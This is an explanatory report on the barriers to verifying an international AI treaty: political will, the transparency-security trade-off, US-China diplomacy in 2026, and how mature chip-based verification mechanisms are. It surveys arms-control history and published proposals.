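# Barriers to verifying an AI treaty: political will, immature technology and the case for starting before a crisis

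## What AI treaty verification must check, and the argument for building it early

Verification is any process by which the parties to an agreement check whether the others are complying. States that agreed to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would need it for much the same reason that the United States and the Soviet Union needed it for nuclear weapons, since each side gives up something valuable in return for a promise. Researchers have drafted several agreements of this kind. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous AI research. MIRI is a research organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. An agreement could also set milder rules, such as a duty to test new models for particular dangers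 before wide release. But governments may not want verification enough to pay for it or submit to it, most of the stronger methods are immature, and building them takes years.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) want a verifier to learn of a violation before the violator gains any meaningful lead. Punishing or stopping the violator is enforcement, which is a separate task.

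### Why agreements centre on chips

Companies build the most capable ("frontier") AI models on specialised chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU, which they house by the thousand in data centres. The chips and data centres together make up AI compute. Developers also need algorithms, data and electricity, but these are hard to keep count of because algorithms and data take up very little physical space and electricity has many other uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, therefore bases its whole scheme on accounting for chips.

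Another advantage of chips is that very few firms can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that advanced chips require, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. Inspectors at a few plants could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre. The chips also cost tens of thousands of dollars each (Epoch AI, *Topic Overview*, 2026), so their owners have reason to keep records of them.

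Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips as well as data centres. Most of the world's tens of thousands of data centres have no AI chips, and some run governments' classified networks. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and a state could probably hide it.

Because chips differ in power, analysts measure their computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one H100 chip. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts their combined capacity at 2 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 per chip. The total capacity that a treaty would have to cover has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to an estimate in Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

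Some proposed rules cover AI research as well as hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) sets out 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with research restrictions, but most of the literature concerns chips.

### Training a model and running it

Developers use AI compute for training and inference. In training, they pass enormous quantities of data through a model and repeatedly adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. At the frontier, this occupies thousands of chips for months, and the chips must constantly exchange their adjustments over fast connections. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, which leaves the weights unchanged. Each copy of the model can run on far fewer chips, with much less traffic to the outside.

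Many proposals limit training, because the largest training runs have tended to produce the most capable models and are hard to conceal. They usually set a compute threshold above which the agreement's rules apply. The threshold can refer to the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run (FLOP) or the speed at which a cluster performs them (FLOP per second). Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

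The threshold is an imperfect proxy for danger. Developers can make an existing model more dangerous with further training that costs little, and once a dangerous model exists, the harm may come from running it. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Most chips that can run AI can also train it, as MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart report points out, so an inspector can't confirm that chips are used only for inference just by looking at them. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could let 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but restrict the group's connection to the outside. The connection would have enough capacity for text, but not for the model adjustments that a large training run must share.

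### Why a state may refuse restraint it cannot check

Baker and colleagues use an example to show the problem with a state taking precautions alone. Suppose that a certain kind of AI system, if its developers are careless, makes it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction. A state that takes precautions by itself weakens its own AI industry and still faces the same danger from every other state's systems. It would have done better to join a general agreement, and perhaps better to do nothing.

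Scher and Thiergart add that the benefits of more capable AI go mainly to whoever develops it, while the risk of catastrophe falls on everyone. A government that thinks the risk is fairly low may therefore race ahead, even if it would have preferred that everyone hold back. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, concludes that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. That confidence could come from trust between the governments or from good evidence, which verification is meant to provide.

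People in the industry describe the same problem. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signatories included senior executives of competing companies.

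Scher and Thiergart concede that the United States could govern frontier AI by domestic law without a treaty, at least for a while, if it kept its lead through export controls on chips and very strong security around its models. Their verification mechanisms are for the case in which this approach is not enough. Even then, a government that wants assurance about a rival may be unwilling to give the rival the same assurance about itself, since inspection can expose secrets.

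### Declared and undeclared compute

Baker and colleagues borrow two terms from computer security. The prover is the state showing that it complies, and the verifier is the state or body that checks. In most agreements each party would be both, though a third party can do the checking, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear materials. Their scheme covers only large-scale activity, meaning thousands of high-end AI chips working for several months, so it does not cover ordinary computers.

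Verification starts with owners and users of large amounts of AI compute confidentially declaring what they have and what they did with it. The verifier then has to establish that the declared uses comply with the rules and that no undeclared uses exist. If both are true, all large-scale use complies. Each task divides further according to how a prover might cheat.

| What the verifier must establish | How a prover might cheat |
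|---|---|
| Declared work took place as described | Reports a prohibited training run as something harmless |
| Declared work meets the rules | Reports honestly, and hopes nobody notices that a required approval is missing |
| Known data centres did no other large-scale work | Uses declared chips for an unreported training run |
| No large hidden clusters exist | Builds a secret data centre, or scatters chips over many small sites |

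A careful violator picks the route with the lowest chance of detection, so the regime is roughly as strong as the smallest of the four chances, *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>4</sub>. If it would catch 90 per cent of violations on three routes and 20 per cent on the fourth, it has, in effect, a 20 per cent chance of catching such a violator. Baker and colleagues note an exception, in which a prover might combine small violations on every route. The parties could counter this by setting stricter limits for each part than for the whole.

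To check a known data centre, a verifier compares the chip-hours available with those it can account for. Ten thousand chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the verifier can confirm how the operator used 7 million of them, any secret work at that site has to fit into the remaining 200,000. Across twenty such sites, however, 4 million chip-hours would be unexplained, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several locations.

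Hidden clusters are hard to detect because nobody has a full list of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to an owning company. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown parties. The unknown owners may not be hiding their chips, and governments have sources that Epoch AI lacks. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner, far more than the few thousand that count as large-scale in the RAND scheme.

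Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each a family of related methods. Any one layer, if fully developed, could cover all four rows of the table, so a state that uses several has a backup if one fails.

1. **On-chip security features:** functions built into the AI chip keep traces of its activity for the verifier to analyse.
2. **Off-chip network taps:** devices that both sides have vetted intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work.
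3. **Off-chip analog sensors:** instruments measure physical signals such as power use, and secure computers check that the declared work is genuine and accounts for the total.
4. **Whistleblower programmes:** employees get protection and incentives for reporting violations.
5. **Interviews:** inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies in their answers.
6. **National intelligence:** states look for violations with their own informants, intercepted communications and cyber operations.

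The layers that depend on people could begin soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

### The argument for starting before a crisis

Scher and Thiergart argue for developing verification early in a few sentences of their report's conclusion. The report appeared in November 2024 and again as a preprint in June 2025.

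1. Ambitious agreements on AI need verification.
2. Most of the strong mechanisms for verification are immature.
3. Maturing and installing them takes serial time, that is, a sequence of steps in which each must wait for the one before, so that extra money or staff cannot shorten it much.
4. Governments may fund the work only once the risk is acute.
5. The time then left for a useful agreement may be shorter than the time the work needs.

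Therefore the work must start earlier.

Scher and Thiergart list six barriers to verification, and the first three provide much of the case for building it early. Verification needs "substantial international political will", its mechanisms are "not yet technologically mature", and testing and implementing them takes time. They warn that "we may not have that time" if governments begin only when risks are acute, for example after a catastrophic AI event. The other three barriers concern AI itself: better algorithms and distributed training, the arrival of superintelligent systems, and new ways of building models that today's mechanisms do not fit.

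They assume substantial political will throughout, comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 but on a global scale. They examine how states could verify an agreement that they already want. They do not address whether or when states will want one, so they state the fourth premise as an "if". The premise also needs its "may", because if governments were never willing to pay before a crisis, the conclusion would have to be addressed to somebody else, such as companies or philanthropists.

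The premises call for different kinds of evidence. The first is a general claim about how states behave, and the record of arms control offers evidence for it, though from other technologies. The second is an empirical claim about the present, which researchers can test by building a mechanism and attacking it to see whether it holds. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, supports this premise, describing the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and in need of further research and testing. The third is partly empirical, since engineers know how long it takes to design and manufacture a chip, and partly a forecast, since nobody has yet installed such a system across the world's AI compute. The fourth and fifth are forecasts.

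Two quantities make the fifth premise precise. Let *L* be the lead time, from the decision to build a mechanism until it works across enough of the world's AI compute for states to rely on it. Let *W* be the response window, the time after an acute risk event in which an agreement is both politically possible and still useful. Such an event could be a catastrophe, but Baker and colleagues also mention a near miss, or an experiment that gives clear evidence of a severe threat. If work starts on the day of the event, the mechanism arrives in time only when *L* ≤ *W*. The fifth premise is that the opposite may hold:

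*L* > *W*

In that case, the work must start at least *L* − *W* before the event. For illustration, a lead time (*L*) of 36 months and a window (*W*) of 12 months would mean starting two years before an event whose date nobody knows. Emergency funding can shorten the lead time, but not below the time taken by steps that must happen in sequence. The window closes when political interest fades or when AI has advanced too far for the agreement to help, whichever comes first.

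*L* differs from one mechanism to another, so the inequality may hold for some and fail for others. Scher and Thiergart name six projects that are likely to need work well in advance:

- flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), secure processors in tamper-proof enclosures that check or limit what an AI chip does;
- mutually trusted data centres, where rivals could re-run samples of each other's declared work without leaking secrets;
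- centralising and tracking the chips that already exist;
- centralising and tracking the supply chain for new ones;
- chips that can run models but cannot practically train them;
- security strong enough to keep a model's weights from leaving a few known sites.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews are not on the list. Scher and Thiergart think that states could have both in place within a year.

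## Political will: why states may want a treaty and still refuse verification

Political will means committed support from the decision-makers whose consent, money or access a measure needs. A government may be willing to sign a treaty but not to admit inspectors, or willing to punish violations but not to fund research that would help detect them. Different people can block each of these commitments.

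### Four kinds of will

| What the government commits to | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|
| Signing limits on AI | The national leader and, in countries such as the United States, the legislators who ratify treaties |
| Admitting inspectors or their devices | The armed forces and security agencies, the companies that own the data centres, and chip makers if the checks depend on their chips |
| Paying for verification research before a treaty exists | Whoever controls the budget, and companies that can lend hardware and engineers |
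| Acting on a detected violation | The leader, the intelligence agencies whose sources the evidence might expose, and any allies whose help sanctions require |

Between the world wars, Britain signed the Washington and London naval treaties, which limited large warships. It also took part in conferences on limiting armies and air forces, but opposed the inspections those limits would have required. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this opposition to the poor state of Britain's defences. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Ministers also feared that if France saw the shortages, it would stop believing Britain's promise to protect it from Germany.

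A state can also withdraw its consent to inspection after signing a treaty. A year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives two reasons. The great powers thought it unlikely that secret violations would seriously threaten them, and effective checks would have required gathering information on civilian biotechnology firms, possibly including their trade secrets. In AI, too, private firms own much of what an inspector would need to see, so their objections are likely to matter again.

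Governments have sometimes paid for technology for other purposes and later used it for verification. The United States and the Soviet Union built spy satellites to gather intelligence before they had agreed to any limits on strategic weapons, and later used them to monitor those limits. Some AI verification research is also useful without a treaty, because companies want secure chips anyway. A mutually trusted data centre is much less useful without an agreement, so it is harder to fund early.

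A government may also keep evidence of cheating to itself. Coe and Vaynman cite research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson on the reasons. Publishing the evidence can weaken other states' reasons to comply, or leave the government unable to detect the next violation. The United States made the opposite mistake in 2003, when it went to war over weapons programmes that Iraq had suspended years before.

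### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals fail to reach agreements that would leave the balance of power unchanged and save them the expense of an arms race. They argue that states refuse to give a rival enough access to verify compliance because the same access would expose other secrets, which the rival could use in a war or an arms race. The usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, leaves out why states refuse the access that could remove that fear.

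They set this out in a model with two states. The prover may secretly try to arm, and the verifier may respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own. If the two make a deal, the verifier rewards the prover for holding back and withdraws the reward if it learns of cheating. The prover will comply when the reward it expects to lose by cheating is at least as large as the profit it expects to make:

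*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλ*(*W* − *V*) − *k*

On the right, *k* is the cost of one attempt to arm, *λ* is the chance the attempt succeeds, and *W* − *V* is how much better off the prover would be as a newly armed state than as a punished one. On the left, *S* is the largest reward the verifier can offer. The prover loses *S* if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons then become known. It also loses *S* if the attempt fails and the verifier detects it, which happens with probability *τ*. The factor *δ*, which is less than 1, discounts the future.

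The inequality sets a minimum for *τ*, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The minimum rises when cheating is quick or would bring a large military gain. In their example, a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance of power less.

Sometimes the verifier can achieve the minimum verification needed without the prover's help. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and press reports could reveal them. The naval treaties therefore needed no inspections. Armies and air forces were harder to verify this way because a state could quickly turn conscripts into soldiers and civilian aircraft factories into military ones.

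If the verifier needs the prover's help, the access must also not reveal so much that the verifier would do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. This security requirement sets a maximum for *τ*, and no deal is possible if that maximum is below the minimum. If inspections revealed only whether the prover was complying, the model would always allow a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

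Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is a clear case of a severe trade-off between verification and a regime's security. The inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the security service that had concealed the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same service guarded him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. Iraq obstructed the visits that most endangered the regime, and senior American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence of cheating when the state has other reasons to keep them out.

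Coe and Vaynman support the theory with archival evidence from Iraq, the interwar conferences and the Cold War. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries. The trade-off arose in some of the most important negotiations, but we cannot infer from case studies how many other failures it explains.

### How better technology can make a deal possible

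This example uses illustrative figures and a simpler rule than the one in the model. Suppose a prover that cheats in secret gains 60 units if it succeeds and loses 40 if the verifier catches it. If *p* is the chance of detection, cheating has no expected gain when 40*p* ≥ 60(1 − *p*), so *p* must be at least 60 per cent.

Suppose also that inspections give the verifier military secrets worth 5 units for every 10 percentage points of detection, and that the agreement itself is worth 20 units to the verifier. Above 40 per cent detection, the verifier would gain more by exploiting the secrets than by keeping the agreement, so the prover cannot safely allow more than that. But the verifier needs 60 per cent, so there is no deal both states can accept, even though both would prefer one.

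| What changes | Detection the verifier needs | Detection the prover can safely allow | Acceptable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 40% | None |
| A new device exposes half as many secrets for the same detection | 60% | 80% | 60–80% |
| The verifier's own satellites and spies already provide the first 30 points | 60% | 70% | 60–70% |
| A milder limit reduces the gain from cheating to 20 units | 33% | 40% | 33–40% |
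| The new device is in use, but the gain from cheating rises to 360 units | 90% | 80% | None |

The new device in the second row resembles a sensor that American negotiators devised in the 1980s for a Soviet missile factory. The sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. The last row is a warning for AI because a secret lead becomes more valuable as AI becomes more powerful, and a device that was good enough for one agreement may not be good enough for the next.

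Technology can also make matters worse. According to *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), small satellites and AI can improve monitoring of an agreement without making it easier to reach, because the same information may help the monitoring state gain a military advantage. In the example, a device that exposed twice as many secrets for each point of detection would reduce the safe maximum from 40 to 20 per cent.

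States could instead ask a third party to inspect and to report only whether the prover was complying. Coe and Vaynman think this would avoid the trade-off in principle, but both states would have to believe that the inspectors were impartial and that the other had not infiltrated them. The United States reportedly infiltrated the inspections in Iraq, even though the United Nations ran them.

### Secrecy and military use of AI

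Harack and colleagues, who include Aaron Scher of MIRI, call the trade-off the central political challenge for some of the AI agreements they examine. They deliberately make two worst-case political assumptions: that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work.

They name three things that determine how severe the trade-off is: how sensitive the information is, how much of it has nothing to do with compliance, and how much the verifier could find out alone. All three make the trade-off severe for AI. A single data centre may hold state secrets, a company's most valuable models and the personal data of millions of customers, so an inspector with full access would see far more than whether the operator had kept to a limit. A rival can estimate from outside how many chips and how much electricity a country has, but it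 can't reliably tell what the chips are computing. Verifying a limit on AI training would therefore need the cooperation of the state being inspected, whereas outside observation was enough to monitor a limit on battleships.

The location of the chips is also sensitive. A verifier would like to visit every declared chip, but armed forces that depend on those chips will not want a rival to know where to attack them. Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centres in movable containers, which the verifier could monitor closely without knowing where they were. They also advise governments to keep AI facilities apart from sensitive military equipment, so that later inspections expose less. Governments could do this now, without a treaty.

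States also have to prove a negative. A state can show that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but to show that it has no secret project, it may have to give inspectors access to many sites where one could be hidden. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that states do not want to give up a technology's civilian benefits to limit its military uses. A treaty therefore could not simply ban AI chips to make inspection easier.

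The severity also depends on what the treaty limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Inspectors would have to see much more to verify the second ban, because production is slow and happens in a few large plants, while bombs can be made quickly on many military bases. By the same reasoning, verifying a limit on large training runs would expose less than verifying a limit on what armed forces do with finished models. Ratings by Harack and colleagues are consistent with this. They think states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect verification to improve only from "very limited" to "limited".

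Negotiators might therefore exempt military sites from verification. The nuclear agreement with Iran similarly provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend the agreement, arguing that Iran might have refused anything more intrusive and that imperfect monitoring can still be enough. The particular risk for an AI treaty is that a state could move a prohibited training run to an exempt site. The parties would at least need to limit the number of chips at such sites and have some way to check that limit.

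In theory, technology could let states verify compliance without revealing any secrets. Harack and colleagues describe a form of computing that would keep an operator's data completely private and still let the operator prove that every computation followed the rules. They expect real systems only to approximate this.

### Distrust of controls in chips

Even a mechanism that reveals very little is useless if the prover suspects that it does something else. This is a particular problem for on-chip mechanisms, the checks built into AI chips. Harack and colleagues think that new ones might require active help from leading chip makers such as Nvidia and its Chinese competitor Huawei. These companies guard their designs closely, and once a factory has made an advanced chip, nobody can examine its whole structure without destroying it. A Chinese official who buys an American chip with a compliance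 feature cannot rule out that the feature also spies on the user or switches the chip off. An American official would have the same worry about a chip from Huawei.

The Chinese government has already acted on this kind of suspicion. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" (hidden means of remote access) in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. In a company post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (2025), its chief security officer, David Reber, also rejected American proposals for a kill switch, which would allow a chip to be disabled remotely. He argued that hackers and hostile states could exploit it and that it would damage trust in American technology. A verification feature could simply record a chip's activity without being able to disable it, but a foreign customer would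 have trouble telling the difference.

The US and Chinese chip industries are separating. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it could buy under licence, and was trying to build its own supply (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If that continues, a verification feature in American chips will cover a shrinking share of China's AI compute, and verification through chips will need Chinese manufacturers as well.

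Harack and colleagues see better political prospects for off-chip mechanisms, which are separate devices elsewhere in the data centre. Such a device can be simple enough for both sides to test, and the two states could even manufacture it together in an older type of factory, which would make it easier to trust. The prover would still have to let the device into its data centre, and its security agencies could object even if the device worked well.

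### US-China diplomacy in 2026

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI several times in 2026. They signed nothing after the first talks on AI guardrails (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). When Xi visited the White House in September, he urged that AI remain under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, 2026, *‘Under human control’*).

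The September visit did produce an agreement to keep talking. A White House fact sheet announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, named after Trump's preferred term for AI, would meet by November. It also announced a communication channel for AI incidents, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

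Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. He said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version is much narrower, since it would allow an AI system to make smaller decisions alone.

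No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control". At the end of the month, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work in practice. The understanding also concerns military AI, where Harack and colleagues expect verification to remain weakest.

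These are small signs of willingness to sign something. Neither Berkowitz's account of the September terms nor Bessent's account of the November ones mentions inspectors, money for verification research or a response to a violation. A dialogue and an incident channel are also easy to accept because neither requires a state to expose much.

The governments' other statements and actions point towards competition. Trump rejected calls to slow the development of frontier AI and wrote that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. He presented his own leadership and regulatory authority as sufficient protection. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent abroad. Bessent called an American lead the best defence against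 dangerous Chinese models. Xi's language is more favourable to limits, but a government can endorse "human control" without letting anyone check its data centres.

Restraint has more support elsewhere in the United States. The German Marshall Fund reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have all backed a slower pace of frontier AI development. Members of Congress were rapidly producing AI bills in September, according to *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (Hendrix, 2026). The companies' support is useful because they own many of the sites that inspectors would visit. But backing a slower pace does not commit the executives to admitting foreign inspectors, and Congress can regulate American companies without foreign inspections.

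### Support for slower AI and support for inspections

Many Americans are worried about AI. The polling centre AP-NORC reported in October that 64 per cent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (discussed by Our World in Data in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026).

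These answers measure concern about AI and its pace, not whether the same people would accept Chinese-approved monitoring devices in American data centres or pay for research on them. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a treaty with China, stricter rules for American companies, or just a delay to a nearby data centre. Another person might fear AI mainly because China could get the most dangerous systems first, and so want the United States to go faster.

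The polls are therefore most relevant to the first kind of will. A president who signed a treaty to limit AI could probably count on some public sympathy, but public opinion has less influence on the security agencies, which would judge an inspection by the secrets it exposed. Opponents of a treaty could also appeal to voters' distrust of China once the details of inspection became known.

### Whether a deal is out of reach

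A pessimist can point out that two governments that call AI a race have agreed only to talk, and that each is trying to depend less on the other. Trump has said that the winner of AI wins everything. If he is right, the gain from cheating would be very large, and in Coe and Vaynman's model monitoring would then have to be very good. The understanding reached in Shenzhen is unwritten and may not last.

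The more hopeful reading is that these are early steps. Dylan Welch, writing in the German Marshall Fund article just before the September summit, had low expectations but thought talks could lay the foundation for more serious coordination later. The leaders have also kept meeting. According to China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), they planned in September to attend the summits each country would host later in the year, and another meeting was due in Miami in mid-December. Harack and colleagues note that cooperation is easier to sustain when the parties expect to deal with each other often, because each can respond sooner if the other cheats.

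Wagman thinks a narrow agreement is possible even though the two countries disagree about surveillance, censorship and military power. Neither gains if AI systems copy themselves beyond anyone's control or help someone carry out a biological attack. She proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid increase in the AI research that AI does by itself, and on which steps developers would pause if those signs appeared. This would limit development less than a permanent cap. But many warning signs would appear first inside companies, so a rival could confirm them only with access that neither government has offered.

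Events in 2026 only partly support the hopeful reading. The two governments signed nothing at their first talks, but by November they had announced a channel and reached a spoken understanding. They have not yet faced a proposal that would require them to reveal secrets, so nobody knows how they would respond to one.

### Whether will is the only real barrier

Some readers may conclude that research on verification addresses the wrong problem, because governments that wanted a treaty badly enough would find ways to check it, and no device will persuade those that don't. Harack and colleagues agree in part, writing that AI computing will remain largely unverifiable without political will, and that a robust system could exist within a few years if the main states became serious about it. An earlier generation of arms-control scholars also regarded domestic politics as the most important obstacle.

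Two historical cases give the objection some support. Intrusive inspections in Germany satisfied the Allies after the First World War, and investigators searched Iraq thoroughly after the 2003 invasion, despite modest resources and an insurgency. In both cases the inspecting side was determined, and existing methods were good enough. But both countries had just lost a war and could not refuse. The United States and China would each have to consent to inspections, so one side's determination would not be enough.

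One argument is that governments often lack political will because they find the available forms of verification unacceptable. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic politics obstructs arms control mainly when there is a severe trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting the inspected country's security. One country's hawks demand inspections strict enough to catch any cheating, and the other country refuses because such inspections would endanger it. A method that detects cheating but reveals less could satisfy both.

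Coe and Vaynman compare two Cold War negotiations. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of their strategic weapons, but similar talks later produced the SALT I agreement. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which had become good enough for each side to monitor the other without inspections. Harack and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, which states accepted only after they had spent decades solving the problem of verification.

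These cases do not isolate the effect of technology, because much else changed between the two sets of Cold War talks, including the size of the Soviet arsenal. The Soviet Union's later acceptance of inspections also owed a good deal to politics. Its leaders decided that the military had been resisting inspections to hide waste and incompetence. States will also sign without verification when they think the stakes are low, as they did with the Biological Weapons Convention. Better verification probably helps most when the stakes are high and each government already wants to restrain itself if the other does too.

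In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal works because both states save the cost of arming or fighting, and the savings pay for a reward for agreeing. This cannot work with a government that prefers an unrestricted race, because a president who expects to win the race cheaply sees no such savings. Trump's public statements do not show whether he is in this position. He may reject a slowdown because he does not believe that China would keep to it, in which case convincing verification could change his mind. Or he may want the United States to go ahead regardless.

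Research on verification may still be possible when a treaty is not. It does not expose data centres, commit anyone to a limit or require a rival's permission, so fewer people can block it than any of the other three commitments. A government that says it is refusing a deal because China's compliance cannot be checked would also have a reason to fund this research.

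## Technological maturity: which mechanisms are ready and what tests show

Research on verification helps only if it produces something that works. Technological maturity is how far a mechanism has come from an idea towards reliable use. A mechanism for checking an AI treaty would normally pass through five stages:

1. **Idea:** someone has published a design, or an argument that the mechanism could work.
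2. **Prototype:** a working version exists, perhaps only in a laboratory or in software.
3. **Adversarial test:** people have tried to defeat it and reported how often they succeeded.
4. **Pilot:** it runs in a real data centre, on ordinary work, for an operator who did not build it.
5. **Use at scale:** it works across enough of the world's AI compute for states to rely on it.

A successful attack can set a mechanism back a stage or two in maturity. A mechanism's maturity also depends on what it is used for. Companies use some of the security features in AI chips every day, but it is unclear whether those features would withstand a government's attempts to break them.

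### Why a treaty sets a higher bar than commerce

Some AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, have a feature called confidential computing, which seals off an area where only approved programs can run and outsiders cannot read the data. A hospital could use it to run a model on patient records in a rented data centre. The company that owns the data centre could in theory attack its own chips, but it would risk its whole business to steal from one customer.

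Under a treaty, the state whose compliance is in question owns the chips. It keeps them for years and can use its intelligence agencies to try to break their security. Scher and Thiergart plan for such an opponent and think it unclear whether existing confidential computing would withstand it, so states might need new chips. When they wrote in 2024, the H100 supported confidential computing only in single-chip setups, while a frontier training run uses thousands of chips at once.

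Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, similarly distinguish between two possible cheaters. A cloud tenant rents chips and controls only the software it runs on them. A hardware operator owns the machines and controls everything on them, including the programs that report what the chips are doing. A monitoring method could therefore be good enough for a cloud company checking its customers but useless to a treaty inspector.

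A customer who distrusts one company's security can also buy from another, whereas two rival states have to accept the same device.

### The main mechanisms

Scher and Thiergart gave each mechanism a feasibility rating. "High" means they know of no major technological obstacle. "Medium" means the mechanism needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. "Low" means a very difficult technical project or one with poor political prospects. They have low confidence in most of the ratings and call the assumptions behind them very optimistic. The table shows the stage each mechanism has reached as a check on a state, with other uses in brackets.

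| Mechanism | How it works | Stage reached | Feasibility rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees who report violations get a safe channel and protection, such as asylum | Idea (established in other fields) | High |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff, ideally on neutral ground | Idea (established in other fields) | High |
| Chip location checks | Servers in known places time a chip's reply to estimate how far away it is | Prototype | High |
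| Confidential computing | A sealed area of the chip runs only approved programs and can confirm which ones ran | Prototype (on sale for commercial use) | Medium |
| Network taps | Devices record or fingerprint the data that passes between chips or leaves the building | Idea, with a small software simulation | High, for the recording devices |
| Power sensors | Meters that the verifier owns measure the electricity that the chips draw | Adversarial test, in the laboratory | High, for the sensors |
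| Re-running declared work | The operator keeps detailed records, and the verifier repeats small samples of the work | Prototype, on small models | Medium |
| FlexHEGs | A secure processor in a tamper-proof enclosure checks or limits what the chip does | Idea, with some parts in development | Medium |

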